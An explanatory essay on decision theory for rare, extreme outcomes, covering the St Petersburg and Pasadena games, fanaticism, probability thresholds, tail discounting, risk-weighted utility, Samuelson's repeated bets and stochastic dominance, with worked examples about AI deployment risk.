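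The dispute began with a gamble that Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713. In the standard version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* sets out, someone flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2^n if that takes n flips. The chance of winning $2 is 1/2, the chance of winning $4 is 1/4, and so on. Every possible result adds $1 to the expected value:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

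The game's expected payout is infinite, so someone who maximised expected money would pay any price to play once, despite a 75% chance of winning $4 or less. The chance of winning more than a given amount roughly halves each time the amount doubles, as it does for a Pareto loss with α = 1. Capping the payout makes its expected value finite here too. If the bank can pay at most 2^40 dollars (about $1.1 trillion), the expected payout is $41.

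Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that an extra dollar matters less to someone who has more. If each doubling of the prize adds the same value for the player, the game is worth as much as a guaranteed $4. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes restore the paradox, because the prizes can be raised until each is worth twice as much *to the player* as the last.

Bernoulli's answer, that an extra dollar matters less to someone who has more, is even less useful for harm. It reduces the weight of the largest wins but increases the weight of the largest losses, since each further dollar lost matters more than the last. Weitzman's infinite result came from the same effect. For deaths, it is hard to see why the millionth should matter less than the first.

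### The Pasadena game

Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, describe a game that has no expected value at all, not even an infinite one. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player wins 2^n/n dollars when n is odd and pays that amount when n is even. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + ⅕ − …

The terms add up to about 0.69 in this order. The same terms add up to half as much if two losses follow each win instead of one. Because the wins alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, the terms can be reordered to give any total, and nothing about the game makes one order correct.

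A total that includes only harms avoids this problem, because numbers with the same sign have the same sum in any order. The problem could affect an analyst who subtracts AI's expected harms from its expected benefits when both have very heavy tails. Capping each would give a definite answer, but one that depends on the caps. For example, counting the Pasadena game's wins up to flip 1,000 and its losses up to flip 1 million would give it a value of about −2.8.

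Kenny Easwaran defends 0.69 on the grounds that the average result will almost certainly be close to that figure if the number of plays is large and fixed in advance. But a player who can stop at any time can almost certainly make a profit even at a much higher price per play.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any certain good, however large, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently greater one. Applied to harm, it means that for any certain harm and any probability above zero, some disaster would be bad enough that risking it at that probability is worse than the certain harm. Ranking options by expected value implies this if harm has no upper limit.

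If the possible harm has a limit, the implication is milder. If the worst possible outcome is the death of all 8 billion people now alive, a single certain death outweighs any chance of that outcome below 1 in 8 billion. Counting future people raises the limit. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, quotes Nick Bostrom's estimate that future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. On that figure, a 1-in-10^40 chance of losing them all counts as a trillion deaths.

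Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that avoiding fanaticism (which they call recklessness) has drawbacks. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers him ten years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any extra life.

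They point out that a similar sequence works for harm. Start with 1,000 certain deaths, and at each step make the death toll ten times larger and 0.1% less likely. Each step seems to make things worse, yet it ends with an almost negligible chance of an enormous disaster. Every theory must do one of three things:

- accept that the remote disaster is worse than 1,000 certain deaths (recklessness)
- hold that, at some step, a tiny fall in probability makes up for any increase in the death toll, however large (timidity)
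- deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C

Beckstead and Thomas mainly discuss the first two. Timidity would follow if harm had a maximum badness, so that beyond some point further deaths hardly counted. If that point were 1 billion deaths, a timid regulator might prefer a 50% chance of 8 billion deaths to a 50% chance of 1 billion, provided the second option also meant a minor injury to one person if the deaths didn't occur. How bad a new disaster was would also depend on how many people had already died in places and times the regulator couldn't affect. Beckstead and Thomas consider timidity about harms especially implausible because it favours gambling with the worst outcomes.

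Recklessness also leads to a paradox. The expected value of the St Petersburg game is greater than any amount it can pay, so a player who maximizes expected value would always trade their winnings for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for every reckless theory, not only expected value. With modest further assumptions, recklessness also makes any chance of an infinite payoff better than any finite payoff.

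### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the counterintuitive conclusion and argues that rejecting it is worse. He distrusts intuitions about small probabilities because people often treat even a 1% risk as zero. In one study he cites, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

One of Wilkinson's arguments resembles the devil's trades. It assumes that "better than" is transitive and that some small cut in probability can always be offset by a large enough increase in value. Repeating the cut makes the probability as small as anyone likes. He admits that an opponent could reject the second assumption.

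Another argument rests on scale independence, the principle that multiplying every value in two options by the same positive number shouldn't change which is better. Suppose someone says that no one-in-a-million chance of saving lives, however many, beats saving 1,000 people for certain. If value is proportional to the number of lives saved, scale independence implies that no such chance beats saving even one person for certain.

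A person might prefer saving 1,000 lives for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, however large. The same person must decide whether any one-in-a-million chance is better than saving one life for certain. If a chance of saving 10 billion is better, multiplying both options by 1,000 reverses the preference, because the person prefers the certain 1,000 lives to a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 trillion. The proportions are the same in both choices. If no such chance is better, then even the smallest certain benefit beats any prize at one in a million. In that case, if the probability falls from certainty to one in a million in tiny steps, at some step a trivial benefit must beat an astronomical one because it is very slightly more likely.

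The principle is most plausible when each life has the same value however many others are at stake, as Wilkinson assumes. It doesn't apply to a company's money, since losing $1 billion could bankrupt a company that could easily absorb a loss of $1 million.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to reject fanaticism is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. In 1777, Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 because a healthy 56-year-old man has about that chance of dying within the day and ignores it. Monton (2019) defends a modern version in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. As Wilkinson describes it, part of Monton's argument is that a person lives only once and makes too few decisions for low-probability gambles to average out.

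Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so actions that each have little chance of success can still do good when many people take them. Small risks of harm from AI can add up in the same way. Suppose a regulator ignores risks below one in a million, and 10 million deployments each carry an independent one-in-10-million chance of catastrophe. The regulator would ignore the risk from every deployment, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

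A related problem arises within a single deployment, because whether a risk passes the threshold depends on how finely its outcomes are described. A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of about 8 × 10^67 orders. Each order is too improbable to pass any plausible threshold, yet one of them must occur. Likewise, an analyst could divide a 1-in-100 chance of disaster into 100,000 precisely described disasters, each with a 1-in-10-million chance, and ignore them all.

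Nicholas Smith, another defender of the approach, lets the threshold vary from one decision to the next. He defends having a threshold by arguing that no decision rule can require infinite precision, so a rule that lets people ignore outcomes with zero probability must also let them ignore outcomes with probabilities very close to zero. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would also need some tolerance, as would each rule after it, until people could ignore every outcome.

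### Applying the threshold to the whole

The obvious repair is to consider all the deployments together and ignore only the extreme ends of the combined distribution. Beckstead and Thomas call the general method tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best, drops the most extreme one-in-a-million of the probability at each end, and averages the rest. The result no longer depends on how finely the analyst describes the outcomes. Pruss (2022) proposes similar trimming as a possible answer to what he considers the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities, which is that they add up over a long enough run.

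This works well for the 10 million deployments. The expected number of catastrophes is 1, and trimming removes only totals of ten or more, so the average stays almost unchanged.

But someone has to decide which choices belong in the set. A set of only ten of these deployments has a combined risk just under one in a million, so a company running ten could ignore it. In the simplest version of tail discounting, adding an eleventh would make the risk from all eleven count. A company, its industry and a national regulator would each choose a different set.

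Kosonen (2023) raises the same issue for people trying to prevent human extinction in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*. According to a forum summary of the paper, spending $1 billion on AI safety might plausibly reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 donors shared the cost, each would reduce the risk by about 1 in 10 billion, and each could dismiss that reduction. Their combined reduction of 1 in 100,000 is still below Buffon's threshold but above the 1 in 144,768 that Condorcet proposed. Kosonen doubts that rationality requires any particular threshold.

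Ignoring probabilities below a threshold also gives strange verdicts near the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, a 1-in-999,999 chance of one death counts for more than a 1-in-1,000,001 chance of a billion deaths. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to fanatical verdicts of its own or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

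Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, explains how tail discounting can still produce fanatical verdicts. Most real choices change a middling probability by a tiny amount. A voter, for example, slightly raises a candidate's existing chance of winning. Tail discounting still counts such changes because the outcome lies well inside the part of the distribution that it keeps. Closing one of the 10 million deployments would reduce the expected number of catastrophes by one in 10 million, and tail discounting would count practically all of that reduction. So once the threshold applies to a total that already includes a substantial chance of catastrophe, tail discounting leads to almost the same choices as expected value.

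### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's theory keeps every probability but gives it a different weight. It starts from the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², one of Buchak's examples. A 1-in-8 chance of winning $8 then gets a weight of 1/64.

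The same function has the opposite effect on losses. Suppose a deployment has a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The worst outcome is −$1 million, and the chance of avoiding it is 0.99, so the value is −$1 million + 0.99² × $1 million, or −$19,900. The expected loss is only $10,000. A cautious person therefore counts a rare loss at almost twice its expected value, and the outlier with a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $100 billion would count as about $2 million a year.

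The table shows the result for 100 such deployments, assuming that each dollar matters equally.

| | Expected loss | Risk-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed separately, then added | $1 million | $1.99 million |
| Assessed together, independent failures | $1 million | $1.52 million |
| Assessed together, one shared fault | $1 million | $1.99 million |

When failures are independent, a company usually avoids the worst total losses, so the deployments are less risky as a group than they seem separately. A shared fault removes that benefit. If each deployment brought in a guaranteed $17,000, a company using this theory would reject every one individually, because $17,000 is less than $19,900. But it would accept all 100 independent deployments as a package, because $1.7 million is more than $1.52 million.

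Wilkinson cites Ray Briggs's criticism that theories of this kind can give one answer when decisions are made one at a time and another when they are planned together, with no clear reason to prefer either. Unlike an expected total, the theory does take into account whether failures coincide. But an analyst can't calculate a risk-weighted total by adding up the deployments' separate figures.

Risk-weighting does not avoid fanaticism either. Beckstead and Thomas note that the weight r(p) is still positive for every positive p, so a large enough payoff can make up for a tiny weight unless utility is bounded. With r(p) = p², the fanatical conclusion about a rare harm is slightly easier to reach than it is under expected value.

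### Samuelson's repeated bets

In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would accept 100 such tosses. The choice seems sensible because 100 tosses have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1-in-2,300 chance of an overall loss.

Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser must refuse a series of 100 tosses if he would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to. After 99 tosses, he would refuse the last one, whatever the earlier results. A series of 100 is therefore worse for him than a series of 99. By the same reasoning, 99 is worse than 98, and so on down to none.

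On this view, the colleague was wrong to think that repetition reduces risk. Repetition makes the average result more predictable, but the standard deviation of the total rises from $150 to $1,500 and the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. Similarly, a company that considers one deployment too risky can't justify running a hundred just by saying that the results will average out.

The theorem assumes that a person would refuse the toss at every relevant level of wealth, which requires extreme caution. Someone with Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would accept a single toss if they had more than $200 in savings. For most people, Samuelson's argument is therefore a better reason to accept the one toss than to refuse the hundred.

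Buchak's theory allows the colleague's original answer. With r(p) = p², one toss is worth −$25, while 100 tosses taken together are worth about $4,150. But agreeing with him makes the verdict depend again on how he groups his choices.

### Background uncertainty

Tarsney tries to justify most ordinary expected-value choices using a much weaker principle, stochastic dominance. Under this principle, one option is better than another only if, for every level of outcome, it is at least as likely to do that well or better. Choosing the dominant option requires no view about how to weigh probability against value.

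Stochastic dominance alone rarely determines which risky option to choose. Suppose one policy is certain to save one life and another has a 1-in-100 chance of saving 200. The second has twice the expected value but is less likely to save at least one life, so neither policy dominates the other.

Tarsney proposes that people who care about the world as a whole should compare total outcomes, which also depend on things they can't affect. Suppose the number of other deaths this year will differ from a forecast by 200 on average, in either direction, with larger differences being exponentially less likely. The table gives the chance of each total after the policy has taken effect.

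| Total deaths | Save one life | 1-in-100 chance of saving 200 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 400 above the forecast | 6.73% | 6.72% |
| At or below the forecast | 50.25% | 50.32% |
| At least 400 below the forecast | 6.80% | 6.88% |

The riskier policy now does better at every level, including these. The certain life rarely determines whether a given total is reached, while saving 200 does so much more often. This requires the background to have fairly heavy tails. With a normal distribution, however wide, the certain life would still do better at the very worst totals.

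The argument also requires enough uncertainty about everything else. In this example, the average difference from the forecast has to be at least about 125 deaths. If the second policy had a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 2 billion people, it would still have twice the expected value, but the average difference would have to be about 1.25 billion deaths. The argument therefore fails when the probability is too small relative to the background uncertainty. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney argues for dominance down to probabilities of at least one in a billion, based on how little anyone knows about the number of inhabited planets.

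This limit affects companies and governments differently. Suppose someone can pay $500,000 a year to remove the outlier's 1-in-100,000 chance of a $100 billion loss. If the background has the same shape and other gains and losses vary by about $63 billion on average, paying gives a better chance of reaching any given level of outcome. A large country's economy may vary that much, but most companies' finances do not. A government could therefore have this reason to follow the expected total even when the company running the deployment does not.

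Wilkinson uses Tarsney's result to argue against rejecting fanaticism. People who reject it would refuse some long shot if they knew exactly how much good had happened in the ancient Indus Valley, whatever the amount was. Yet if they are uncertain enough about that history, the long shot dominates and they have to accept it. They would then accept it knowing that enough archaeology would lead them to refuse it. Tarsney accepts that background uncertainty can change what a person ought to do.

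Where dominance doesn't settle a choice, he thinks a person may choose either way. His 2023 paper supports this middle position by arguing against anti-fanaticism, the view that rationality requires people to give remote chances only limited weight. He proves that the general form of anti-fanaticism, which also covers small changes to middling probabilities, can't be combined with three principles: that preferences are not circular, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. Someone who accepts all three can still decline to rank a remote chance of a vast harm against a certain smaller one. A regulator who took this view could count ordinary risks at their expected value and could choose whether to do the same for the most remote ones.
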